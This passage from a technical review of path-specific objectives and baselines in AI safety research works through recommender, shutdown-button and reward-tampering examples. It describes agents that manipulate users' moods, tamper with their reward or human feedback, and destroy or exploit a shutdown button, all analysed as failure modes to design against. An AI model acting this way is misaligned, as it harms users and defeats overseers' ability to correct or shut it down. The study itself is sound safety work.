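A designer rarely knows $Z_{\bar a}$ and has to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues place two conditions on the estimate, $\bar z$.

The estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, because that would open a new path from the action to the reward. Suppose the designer of the news app needs the mood the user would have had after seeing sports, and estimates it from how fast the user scrolls after seeing the actual content. If the agent shows politics, the user becomes agitated and scrolls faster, so the estimate is "agitated". The calculation then gives politics 9 clicks and sports 5, the same as without the block, and the agent again gains by agitating the user. An estimate that uses only the user's behaviour before the agent's choice avoids this problem.

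The estimate must also not depend on the policy in training, because standard proofs that a learning algorithm will settle on a good policy assume that the problem stays the same while the algorithm learns. For example, a calm user of the news app might instead click 5 times on sports and 6 on politics, while an agitated user clicks 3 times on sports and 2 on politics. If we fill in the mood that the current policy would produce, a policy that shows sports gives a calm mood, so politics looks better. Once the policy switches to politics, the filled-in mood is agitated, so sports looks better. A learner that always moves to the better action will alternate forever. With a fixed default of sports, the filled-in mood stays calm and the learner settles on politics.

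The definition of the objective does not guarantee this second condition, because it sets only the current action to the default and later actions follow $\pi$. If $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow in the future, the delicate state after the first step can depend on the agent's own policy. A designer can prevent this by also fixing the default behaviour for every later step.

### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

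Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the delicate state $n$ steps ahead. The last row below shows the ordinary objective for comparison.

| Baseline | Value filled in | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar z\sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | a default policy $\bar\pi$ worth trusting, and a good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | $\bar z\sim\hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t)$ | a rule for how the delicate state usually develops |
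| Fixed-state baseline | $\bar z=z_t$ | a record of the delicate state, and reason to expect little change |
| Ordinary objective | $\bar z\sim p_\pi(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | nothing extra, but the control incentive remains |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled. The designer starts a simulation from the current state, lets the default policy choose an action, works out the next state, and repeats this $n$ times. Only the delicate part of the result enters the agent's reward calculation. If $q_k(s,z)$ is the probability of being in state $(s,z)$ after $k$ simulated steps, each further step updates it by

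$$q_{k+1}(s',z')=\sum_{s,z,a}q_k(s,z)\,\bar\pi(a\mid s,z)\,P(s',z'\mid s,z,a),$$

where the last factor is the probability that action $a$ leads from $(s,z)$ to $(s',z')$. Summing $q_n$ over the robust states gives the distribution of $\bar z$. For the news app, $\bar\pi$ might show sports every day, and the simulation would have to predict how a user's mood responds to a week of sports.

A state baseline skips the simulation and directly assumes a rule for the delicate state, for example that a user's favourite topic grows slightly more appealing each week. Such a rule still reflects some default behaviour, because tastes develop in response to what people see. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe the state baseline as a special case of the policy baseline, to the extent that averaging over a default policy yields such a rule.

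The fixed-state baseline is the simplest, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The discussion suggests freezing the initial delicate state, $Z_0$, as the recommender experiment does, but the formal list of baselines freezes the current state, $z_t$. The two versions are the same on the first day but can differ once the delicate state changes. For a news-app user who was calm on the first day and is now agitated, freezing the initial mood favours sports, while freezing the current mood favours politics.

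Estimating the effect exactly is usually impossible. For effects that take more than one step, even experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect, because one variable has to take two values at once, an obstacle Pearl found. The robust state after the first step must carry the influence of the agent's actual action to the rewards and the influence of the default action to the next delicate state. A designer with a simulator can avoid this problem by simulating the same user under both the actual and default actions, with the same random events. If the designer instead draws $\bar z$ afresh from the distribution above, the filled-in mood may not be the one this user would have had, and the calculation resembles an interventional effect more than a natural one.

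A poor estimate does not bring the control incentive back, because all three baselines produce a model with no directed path from the action to the delicate state. A crude simulation or a wrong rule does affect which action the agent prefers.

### How the baseline selects the action

In the news app, two acceptable baselines lead to different choices. If the default is sports, the filled-in mood is calm and the agent chooses sports, which gets 5 clicks to 4 for politics. If the default is politics, the filled-in mood is agitated and the agent chooses politics, which gets 9 clicks to 3 for sports. Neither agent has an incentive to control the user's mood, but the one with the politics default still agitates the user.

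Now suppose the default leaves the user calm with probability $q$. The agent values sports at $5q+3(1-q)=3+2q$ clicks and politics at $4q+9(1-q)=9-5q$. The two are equal at $q=6/7$, or about 86%. The agent shows sports if $q$ is higher than this and politics if it is lower. A designer could pick a default that seems fairly harmless, such as a feed that leaves 80% of users calm, and still get an agent that shows politics.

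The agent's choice also depends on the type of baseline. Suppose the user is agitated today and the agent is choosing tomorrow's content. A policy baseline of showing sports from now on might imply that the user will be calm tomorrow, in which case the agent chooses sports. With a fixed-state baseline that holds the user's mood at today's level, it chooses politics. With a state baseline, the choice depends on how quickly the designer thinks agitation fades. If half of agitated users calm down by the next day, politics gets more expected clicks than sports, 6.5 to 4. If seven in eight do, sports gets more, 4.75 to 4.625.

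In some problems, the baseline doesn't change the agent's choice. The recommender from the first section earns more clicks with the outrage feed than with the mixed feed from every user, with or without a taste for outrage. With the mixed feed as the default, the outrage feed earns 5.8 clicks and the mixed feed earns 3.8. With the outrage feed as the default, they earn 7.8 and 3.3. An interaction between the action and the delicate state is enough for the baseline to change the size of the direct effect, but the baseline changes the agent's choice only if different values of the delicate state favour different actions.

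### Barging past someone

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is slow and earns only a small reward. A person blocks the short way, and the agent can push the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
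| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a return of 10. If the designer fills in the person's position as "on the path", the short way stays blocked in the agent's calculation whatever the agent does. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way for a return of 1. Barging first and then taking the long way would also return 1, but a small penalty for delay, such as the ice cream melting, would make going the long way immediately the only best choice.

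The low return is intended, because the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. To check the behaviour, Farquhar and colleagues score it with an "oracle" return that deducts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent then scores $-1$ and the path-specific agent scores 1. A designer could add this penalty to the reward in this toy problem, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody knows how to write one.

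Farquhar and colleagues then make the agent fallible, so that it acts at random with probability 0.1 at each step. It sometimes barges by accident and, since the person is already in the river, then takes the short way. They report an average return of 1.43 for this agent, more than the 1 it would earn without errors, because a few accidents lead to the reward of 10. Calculated by hand, the average is 1.30 if a random action is equally likely to be any of the three, and 1.45 if it is always one of the two that the agent did not intend. On the oracle measure, the fallible agent averages 0.9. Adapting to the accident improves this score too, because a push followed by the short way scores $-11+10=-1$, while a push followed by the long way scores $-10$.

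The agent adapts this way only if the designer freezes the current state. If the designer freezes the person's current position after the accident, the agent values the short way at 10 and takes it. If the designer had frozen the initial position for the whole episode, the agent would still value the short way at 0 and would go the long way round even though nobody was blocking the path. Farquhar and colleagues prefer the adaptive agent because it responds to changes in the world without having a reason to cause them.

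So far the filled-in position has been the harmless one. Suppose instead that the designer makes barging the default action, and the agent expects to take the short way at later steps. From the next step on, the calculation uses the river as the person's position, whatever the agent does now. Barging and waiting (by trying the blocked short way) each earn 0 now and 10 afterwards, while the long way earns 1. The agent therefore rejects the long way and is indifferent between waiting and barging.

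The agent still has no control incentive, because it gains nothing by moving the person. But if it waits, the real person stays on the path and the agent faces the same tie at the next step. If it breaks ties at random, it will eventually barge. If it always waits, it never reaches the ice cream, even though it values every wait at 10. Removing an agent's reason to do harm does not give it a reason to avoid harm, so only a sensible default keeps the person dry in this example.

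### Earlier proposals as choices of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues argue that several earlier designs for safe agents are path-specific objectives with different baselines. One is the frozen preference model in *Agent Incentives*, which in the terms above uses a fixed-state baseline. The recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions doesn't affect that model, so the recommender has no incentive to change them. It still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, and so to offer content the user would like.

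The data used to train the model then determine which state is frozen. *Agent Incentives* warns that the model must predict the original user's clicks, excluding changes of opinion caused by earlier posts, and suggests predicting the clicks each post would get if the platform offered it alone. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) suggests training the model on data from users who each saw only one post. If the news app's model learned from users who had been reading politics for months, it would predict 9 clicks for politics and 3 for sports. If it learned from calm newcomers, it would predict 4 for politics and 5 for sports. Neither frozen model gives the agent an incentive to change anyone's mood, but the agent would choose politics with the first and sports with the second.

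Carey, Langlois and colleagues also warn that an agent having no incentive to control one variable means little in practice if another variable closely tracks it. Suppose an agent gets credit for long sessions, and agitated users stay longer. The agent may then choose the same content as an agent that was trying to agitate them.

Current-reward-function optimisation applies the same idea to reward tampering, in which an agent alters the process that computes its reward. The delicate state is the reward function, and the agent evaluates every future with the version it has now. It therefore gains nothing by rewriting the function to always return the maximum, because it evaluates that plan with the current function. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a fixed-state baseline as well. If the designers correct the reward function halfway through, an agent that freezes the current version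 will use the corrected one from then on, while an agent that freezes the initial version will keep using the faulty one.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, cites Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016), who found that self-modification is harmless when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. A "hedonistic" agent, which evaluates them with whatever utility function it will have at the time, is dangerous. An "ignorant" agent, which doesn't account for the effects of self-modification, may modify itself out of indifference, much as an agent whose default is to barge may barge.

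Counterfactual reward functions are another response to tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding the agent according to the reward function that would have resulted from a different course of action. Farquhar and colleagues read this as a policy baseline, with the added assumption that the reward function does not directly influence the rest of the state. For example, a household robot that learns from its owner's answers which chores matter might earn more reward by asking leading questions until the owner says that only the easy chores count. With a counterfactual reward function, leading questions would not increase its reward, because the reward depends on the answers the owner would have given under the default policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) likewise propose a reward function that depends on what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

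Two other proposals fit less neatly. Taylor (2016) describes an agent that maximises a quantity while ignoring its influence through a chosen channel, and fills that channel with the values it would have had under some natural decision. This is close to Pearl's construction, but it mostly covers single decisions and has no separate robust state. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) move each agent in a population to a new environment at every step, so that it does not immediately benefit from the changes it makes. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a restricted policy baseline that draws on a fixed pool of environments. Because the environments repeat after a fixed number of steps, an agent eventually returns to users it has already influenced. The filled-in state then depends on the agent's earlier actions, which violates the condition about downstream variables, and the incentive weakens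 but does not disappear. The environments also diverge over time, so they no longer match the situation in which the agent is deciding. A further proposal, decoupled approval, uses the agent's own policy as the default.

Some recent work adopts the general idea without settling which baseline to use. A June 2025 revision of the paper by Carey, Langlois and colleagues groups various proposals for safe AI as path-specific objectives. *The Veto Variable* lists both current-reward optimisation and counterfactual evaluation as conditions that remove the incentive to tamper. But the two can lead to different behaviour in an agent that learns its reward function from people. Evaluating plans with the current function keeps any influence the agent has already had on it, whereas a counterfactual function can exclude that influence if the default course starts early enough.

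*MONA* (2025) cuts the path at the other end, by removing later rewards from the objective for the current action. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains an agent to optimise one step at a time, with approval that takes the longer term into account. The paper uses the graphical test from *Agent Incentives* to show that the agent has a control incentive over the state and rewards that follow directly from its current action, but not over later ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, no equation in the objective is missing an input, so the designer does not have to decide what the later states would have been under a default.

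This method blocks more than a path-specific objective does. A recommender trained this way would get no credit for the loyalty it builds through good service unless the overseer considered loyalty when giving approval. The overseer has to judge which long-term effects deserve credit, including whether a change in a user's tastes counts for or against a recommendation.

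## Doing nothing, the usual course, a trusted policy, or the agent's own policy

The default in a path-specific objective determines which version of the delicate state the agent plans for, so a designer needs a reason for choosing it. Researchers have proposed defaults based on the agent's absence, what normally happens, behaviour that someone has judged safe, and the agent's own behaviour. Much of this debate concerns impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving the world away from a baseline, but the same defaults can also fill in a blocked path.

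### Three meanings of doing nothing

"Doing nothing" can mean several things, though it looks like the neutral choice because it seems to leave the world as it would be without the agent. It can mean a no-op, where the agent is running and outputs something that the designer has labelled as nothing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of an empty string. It can also mean that someone switches the agent off for one step, so that whatever backup exists takes over, or that nobody ever deployed the agent.

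These meanings can lead to different behaviour. In the news app, sports leaves the user calm and politics agitates them. If the default leaves the user calm with probability $q$, the agent values sports at $3+2q$ clicks and politics at $9-5q$, so it shows sports only if $q$ is above $6/7$, or about 86%. With invented figures for what the user would do in each case:

| Meaning of "nothing" | What the user does | Chance of being calm | Value of sports | Value of politics |
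|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | looks at an empty page | 90% | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Off for one session | opens a rival app | 70% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Never deployed | reads a newspaper | 95% | 4.9 | 4.25 |

The agent shows politics if "nothing" means being off for a session, and sports otherwise.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use a baseline world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. They want a powerful AI to pursue a simple goal, such as filtering spam, without changing much else. Its utility is $U=u-\mu R$, where $u$ rewards the goal, $R$ measures the AI's impact and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty.

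For this comparison to make sense, the AI must have some chance of staying off. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sending the start-up signal along a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The baseline is then the probability distribution over worlds in which the signal failed. Designers can make that failure as unlikely as they wish, because a probability conditional on an event doesn't depend on how likely the event was. The wire also specifies what physical event keeps the AI off, which an instruction to imagine the AI doing nothing leaves open.

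A world without the AI still contains people's reactions to its absence. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal failed, people would probably just try turning the AI on again, so the designers may have to stop the AI from taking those later attempts into account. An AI can also affect the world just by being there. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing it in a box that hides whether it is active, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions.

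A no-op baseline leaves out the effects of the agent's presence, because the agent is present in both worlds. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out this difference between Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline and the no-op that later work adopted. The difference matters for a recommender because readers who learn that an algorithm picks their news might trust all of it less, even on a day when the algorithm shows them nothing. Unlike a no-op baseline, a never-deployed baseline counts that loss of trust as an effect of the system.

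Doing nothing can also be the default for a blocked path. *Simplified explanation of stratification* describes an AI that calculates expected utility with a chosen variable fixed at the value it would have if the AI did nothing. Overwriting a piece of paper to change that variable doesn't change the calculation, so the AI has no reason to do it.

### When the no-op is a crash

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but it can be disastrous for a system that has to keep controlling something. Naiff and Goel repeat the example of a self-driving car about to enter a curve, which crashes if it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues add that starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. If the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from the first moment can also end in a crash, whereas the human would have kept driving if the agent had never been deployed.

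*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes how an unsafe no-op weakens an impact measure. On a winding road, a no-op at any point leads to a crash, so almost any driving avoids a penalty when compared with that baseline. For example, an agent that spills coffee in the car isn't penalized, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

In a path-specific objective, the same no-op causes a different problem, because the agent responds to an injury that never happened. If the designer treats the passenger's health as delicate and sets it to the value it would have under the no-op, the agent plans its route as if the passenger had just been in a crash. The agent has no incentive to injure the passenger, but it might get more credit for driving to a hospital than to the passenger's office.

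A recommender may not have a no-op. In the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues use, each action is a choice of article type, so the system always shows something. A designer could add a blank page as an action, but users react to blank pages too. A platform that has never shown one would have no data on how it affects users' tastes.

The 2018 paper suggests that following the road would be a better default for the car, but adds that such a default is hard to define independently of the task. An instruction to stay in lane would be useless for a recommender system. Cars usually follow the road and also ought to, so the example doesn't show which of these makes following the road a good default.

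### What happens by default and what should happen

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argues that a baseline should describe what happens by default, not what should happen. In the discussion of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which she posted as Vika (2020), a commenter called adamShimi noted that the baseline sometimes describes what should happen and sometimes what should not, such as a car killing a pedestrian, and asked whether an impact measure should take this into account. Krakovna replied that the baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause, since an agent penalised for those effects would try to prevent them. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input about the particular environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid.

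The commenter pointed out that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna answered that impact measures don't account for such judgments. She compared doing nothing to never being deployed. If someone dies while an agent is not deployed, the death is not the agent's responsibility or part of its impact. She thought the intuition came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility.

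Her comparison works for a stranger who dies of an illness while a cleaning robot stands idle, but it fails for the car. If nobody had deployed the agent, no driverless car would be heading for the curve. The crash after a no-op happens only because the agent drove the car there, so including the crash in the baseline excuses harm that the agent set up. The designer has to choose whether the default is what happens after a no-op or what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent.

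A designer can keep the default descriptive by basing it on statistics. Most drivers follow the road, so following the road is the usual course, and nobody has to judge whether crashing is bad. But the designer still has to decide whose behaviour counts. Where most drivers speed, a default based on all drivers would include speeding. For the news app, the usual course might be whatever rival apps show. If they show politics in 40% of sessions and sports in the rest, the user would be calm in 60%, and the agent would choose politics, by 6 clicks to 4.2. The default would accurately describe the industry, but the agent would agitate its users in every session.

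How much this matters depends on what the baseline is for. If an analyst wants to know how many clicks an app gains by agitating people more than its rivals do, the industry's behaviour is the right comparison, even if it is bad for users. An agent trained on a path-specific objective, however, picks the content that works best on users in the mood the default would produce. A designer who doesn't want content aimed at agitated people therefore needs to know whether the default agitates them.

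Lindner and colleagues hold that, even in impact measures, the baseline should be a safe policy, one under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. On this view, the no-op is the wrong baseline for a car, however accurately it predicts what an idle controller would do. A designer can apply Krakovna's approach to a new environment without asking anyone what is good there, but this helps little when the system's inaction is dangerous.

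### Policies that someone has to trust

Farquhar and colleagues recommend using a trustworthy policy to choose the default action. Any default that doesn't depend on the agent's action removes the control incentive, so the graphical test can't distinguish a policy that treats users well from one that agitates them. Someone must therefore have judged the policy beforehand, independently of the objective, by watching it run or by understanding how it works.

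Experts could supply a policy they know to be safe, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this can be slow and is not always feasible. They think researchers still have to find safe baselines for continuous control before impact measures can work in such tasks. For a car, engineers might use a lane-keeping system with a long safety record. For a news app, it is less clear who should choose the policy, because an editor, a regulator and the platform's owner would each trust a different feed. Users might choose one, such as a feed in order of publication, and they have a strong claim to do so because the preferences at stake are theirs. But if they have used the app for a year, it may already have shaped the preferences they choose with.

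The default policy doesn't have to be good at the task, because only the delicate part of the simulated state enters the agent's reward calculation. The policy only has to be safe for that part. For example, a policy that drives slowly and stays in its lane could be a good default for a taxi even if it is too slow to use in service, and an agent trained against it could still learn to arrive on time. A designer who already has a trusted policy might therefore want to train another agent instead of deploying the trusted one.

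Alex Turner, who also works on impact measures, suggests in the discussion with Krakovna that designers could train a "dumber" inaction policy and use it instead of the no-op at each state. This policy would encode what should normally happen, and the impact measure would then in effect improve on it. For the car, the simple policy might keep to the lane and brake for obstacles. Spilled coffee would count as an effect again, because the coffee would stay in its cup under the simple policy.

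A simpler policy is easier to inspect, but training it still requires the designer to choose a reward or a set of examples. If the news app's simple policy learned to maximise clicks, it would show politics, which earns 9 clicks compared with 5 for sports. The default would then agitate the user, and the agent would choose politics too. If the policy learned to copy a cautious editor who always picks sports, the agent would choose sports. Under Turner's suggestion, the designer still has to judge what should happen, but does so when training the default, which may be easier.

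In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues use a default policy that picks article types uniformly at random. A random policy has no aim, but it isn't neutral. Users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so random articles also shift their tastes. In the news app, a random choice between sports and politics leaves the user calm half the time, so the agent values politics at 6.5 clicks and sports at 4, and it shows politics in every session.

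### Using the agent's own policy

The agent's own behaviour needs no outside judge, and it describes the world the agent will actually be in. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalises an idea of this kind that Chris Olah came up with. Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the blocked variable and $C$ the outcome that matters. The agent's policy is a probability distribution $d$ over actions, and $d'$ is an alternative that it considers. The value of the alternative is

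$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}[U(C)],\quad A\sim d,\ A'\sim d',\ B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\ C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B)).$$

The calculation draws one action, $A$, from the current policy and computes its effect on the blocked variable. It then draws another action, $A'$, from the alternative policy and computes the outcome of $A'$ with the blocked variable set to that value. A policy $d$ is optimal if it is a best response to the values of the blocked variable that it produces itself, $d\in\arg\max_{d'}v_d(d')$.

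Taylor notes that such a policy always exists, by a fixed-point theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani, and that software for finding Nash equilibria in games can compute one. The guarantee depends on letting the agent randomise, as Taylor's example of a shutdown button shows. The agent has four actions. Its utility is the number of paperclips it makes if the button stays unpressed, while a pressed button rewards it for shutting down:

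| Action | Final state of the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads humans to press the button | pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button and collect 9. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's current policy leads to a pressed button. Under Taylor's rule, the four actions are worth $10p$, $5p$, $10(1-p)$ and $9(1-p)$, in the order of the table. Shutting down beats pressing the button first unless $p=0$, and making 10 paperclips beats destroying the button unless $p=1$. In each of those two cases, another action beats both of the tied ones, so the agent never presses or destroys the button.

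That leaves shutting down and making 10 paperclips. If $p$ is below one half, making paperclips is better, but if the agent always makes paperclips, the button is pressed and $p$ would be 1. If $p$ is above one half, shutting down is better, but if the agent always shuts down, the button is not pressed and $p$ would be 0. The only consistent solution is $p=1/2$, where the agent shuts down or makes 10 paperclips with equal probability. Each action is then worth 5.

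The agent never actually receives this 5. Its utility is always 0, because the button is unpressed whenever it shuts down and humans press the button whenever it makes paperclips. The calculation pairs each action with a button state from a separate run of the same policy, and in half of those pairs the action suits the button. A fixed default would at least give the agent one clear aim. If the default is to shut down, the button stays unpressed in the calculation and the agent makes paperclips, while if the default is to make paperclips, the button is pressed in the calculation and the agent shuts down.

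The separate draw also makes the agent ignore useful evidence. One comment on Taylor's post describes a coin that decides whether someone will press a button. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which has value only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which has value only if it isn't. If the paperclip is then worth 3 and the staple 2, following the coin would earn 2.5 on average. But in Taylor's calculation, the button depends on a different toss from the one the agent saw, so following the coin scores 1.25 and always making paperclips scores 1.5. The agent therefore makes paperclips whatever the coin shows. Pearl's construction uses the same background setting for both parts of the calculation, so the button would match the coin and the agent would follow the coin.

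Commenters disagreed about whether this was a fault. One thought the agent should ignore the coin, since the coin matters only through its effect on the button. Another wanted an agent that notices signs of an approaching shutdown and limits the damage without trying to influence the decision.

The self-consistent policy can be hard to find by hand, as a longer version of the game shows. The agent has ten steps and can make one paperclip at each. Humans press the button once it has made eight, and the agent can see this happen. After a press, its utility is the number of steps it spends shut down. Taylor proposed making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, which is worth 5. A commenter found a better response to that policy, worth 6, in which the agent makes eight, looks at the button, and continues only if nobody has pressed it. A later comment gives a corrected solution.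 Making paperclips until someone presses the button is worth $10-8p$, and shutting down immediately is worth $10p$. The two are equal at $p=5/9$, so the agent makes paperclips with probability $5/9$ and otherwise shuts down. Its calculated utility is about 5.6 and its real utility about 1.1.

### Three consistent policies for one user

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent policy, but there may be several. In the news app, let the agent show sports with probability $q$. The user is then calm with probability $q$, and the values are again $3+2q$ for sports and $9-5q$ for politics. Three policies are best responses to themselves:

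- Always sports ($q=1$). The filled-in mood is calm, and sports gets 5 clicks to 4.
- Always politics ($q=0$). The filled-in mood is agitated, and politics gets 9 clicks to 3.
- Sports with probability $6/7$. Both are worth $33/7$, or about 4.7 clicks, so the agent has no reason to change the mixture.

A policy that agitates the user in every session therefore satisfies the rule, because politics is the best thing to show someone whom politics has already agitated. The agent gets no credit for causing the agitation, but it takes the agitation as given even though its own policy keeps producing it.

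Which policy a learner reaches depends on where it starts. If it shows sports in more than six sessions out of seven, sports looks better and it moves towards always showing sports. If it shows sports less often, it moves towards always showing politics, so an agent that starts by choosing at random ends up there. The mixture at exactly six in seven is unstable, because any small departure from it grows. Writing a rule that picks the harmless policy from among the consistent ones would require the same judgment of harm as choosing a trusted default.

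### Leaving one distribution fixed

Stuart Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* keeps Taylor's two distributions over actions but lets the agent optimise only one of them. The other stays fixed and determines the blocked variable. If $e$ is the background evidence, the agent maximises

$$\sum_{b,c}U(c)\,P(c\mid a,b,e)\,P(b\mid e),$$

where the last factor would ordinarily be $P(b\mid a,e)$. Removing $a$ from it makes the blocked variable independent of the agent's choice. But $P(b\mid e)$ still requires some assumption about what the agent does, and Armstrong grants that there may be no natural one.

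A reply to his note objects that the fixed distribution doesn't reflect the agent's real behaviour. If the distribution consists of random actions, and random actions never lead humans to press a shutdown button, the agent is confident that nobody will press it and spends no effort checking whether somebody has. The random default in the news app has the same problem. The agent plans for a user who is agitated half the time and expects 6.5 clicks from politics, but the user is always agitated and clicks 9 times.

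One compromise from the discussion was for the agent to take its past actions and observations into account and assume a random choice only for its present action. Once it had done something that might lead to a shutdown, it would start watching the button. One objection was that the agent might want to turn itself into one that keeps its present beliefs about the button forever, since it models the button as independent of what it does. Another suggestion was to use a fixed distribution that happens to predict the agent well, which would make the default both stable and realistic.

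A comment written three years later describes a more serious flaw. The formula conditions on the state of the button, so the agent can exploit what that state reveals. It can enter a lottery and arrange for someone to press the button if it loses. If the button is unpressed, the agent must have won. So if the fixed distribution makes an unpressed button 90% likely, the agent calculates at least a 90% chance of winning, however small its real chance. This gives the agent a strong reason to tie the button to its own schemes, which blocking the path was supposed to prevent. Taylor's formula avoids this because it sets $B$ by intervention, and setting the button to "unpressed" gives no evidence about a lottery held earlier.

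### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also uses the agent's own policy as the default when training agents on human feedback. It considers an agent that could tamper with this feedback, such as a personal assistant that makes its user easier to please, for instance by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings. The feedback is treated as approval, a score for how good an action is in the long run, so the agent only has to pick the highest-scoring action at each step.

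Ordinarily, an agent acts and then receives a score for that action, so an action that tampers with the feedback inflates its own score. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks for a score on the other (the query), and learns only from that score. The action it carries out may still corrupt the score, but the corruption no longer favours that action.

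Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1, tampering deserves 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. An ordinary agent reads 1 after honest work and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that tampers 30% of the time reads an average of $1+3=4$ when it queries honest work and $0+3=3$ when it queries tampering. Honest work averages 1 point higher at any rate of tampering.

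Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probability of each action directly. If $k$ is the query, $\delta(s,k)$ its true approval in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ the corruption in the state after the action, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)].$$

The corruption separates from the query because the agent draws the two actions independently. The final factor is zero because the action probabilities must sum to 1, so raising some lowers others. This leaves the update that an agent with uncorrupted feedback would make.

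Farquhar and colleagues read this as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own, sampled afresh. That seems to break their condition that the filled-in value must not depend on the policy in training. The dependence does no harm here because the proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every query's score, so the ranking of the actions stays the same even as the agent learns and the default changes. This is the no-interaction case, in which a direct effect is the same under every reference.

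The agent collected apples in a simulated 3D building. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large one worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. The agent read its feedback from the distance between two blocks, which it could push or throw. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They tested two learning methods, policy gradients and Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

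| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, not read from the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards comes from approval, since an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't go out of its way to reach the blocks. Decoupling then cuts tampering by half or more. With policy gradients, it brings the rate down to that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks, which still knocks into them sometimes. Each result averages only two training runs, though tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for all except the ordinary agents. A network trained on the true rewards supplied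 the approval scores, standing in for a person who judges every action accurately. A real supervisor would find it harder to be accurate, because decoupling requires them to score actions whose results they never see.

Uesato and colleagues think the assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises the score for queries about that same action, which they call a self-aggrandizing action. Showing politics in the news app is an example. Suppose the app shows one kind of content, then asks the user to rate either kind, and the ratings match the click table. After seeing politics, the user rates politics at 9 and sports at 3. After seeing sports, the user rates politics at 4 and sports at 5. The average ratings are once more $9-5q$ for politics and $3+2q$ for sports, so decoupled approval moves towards politics whenever the app shows it in more than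 one session in seven. Uesato and colleagues suspect their guarantee could still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step. For this user, that means keeping politics below one session in seven from the start of training.

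## When the comparison with inaction begins

A designer who has defined "doing nothing" must still choose when the inaction starts. We can compare an agent that has been working for an hour with one that never started, or with one that skipped only its last action. Researchers have studied this choice mostly for impact penalties, which use baselines differently than path-specific objectives do.

With the impact penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

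$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

at each step, where $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The ordinary reward $r$ stays as it is, whereas a path-specific objective computes it as if the delicate state had its baseline value.

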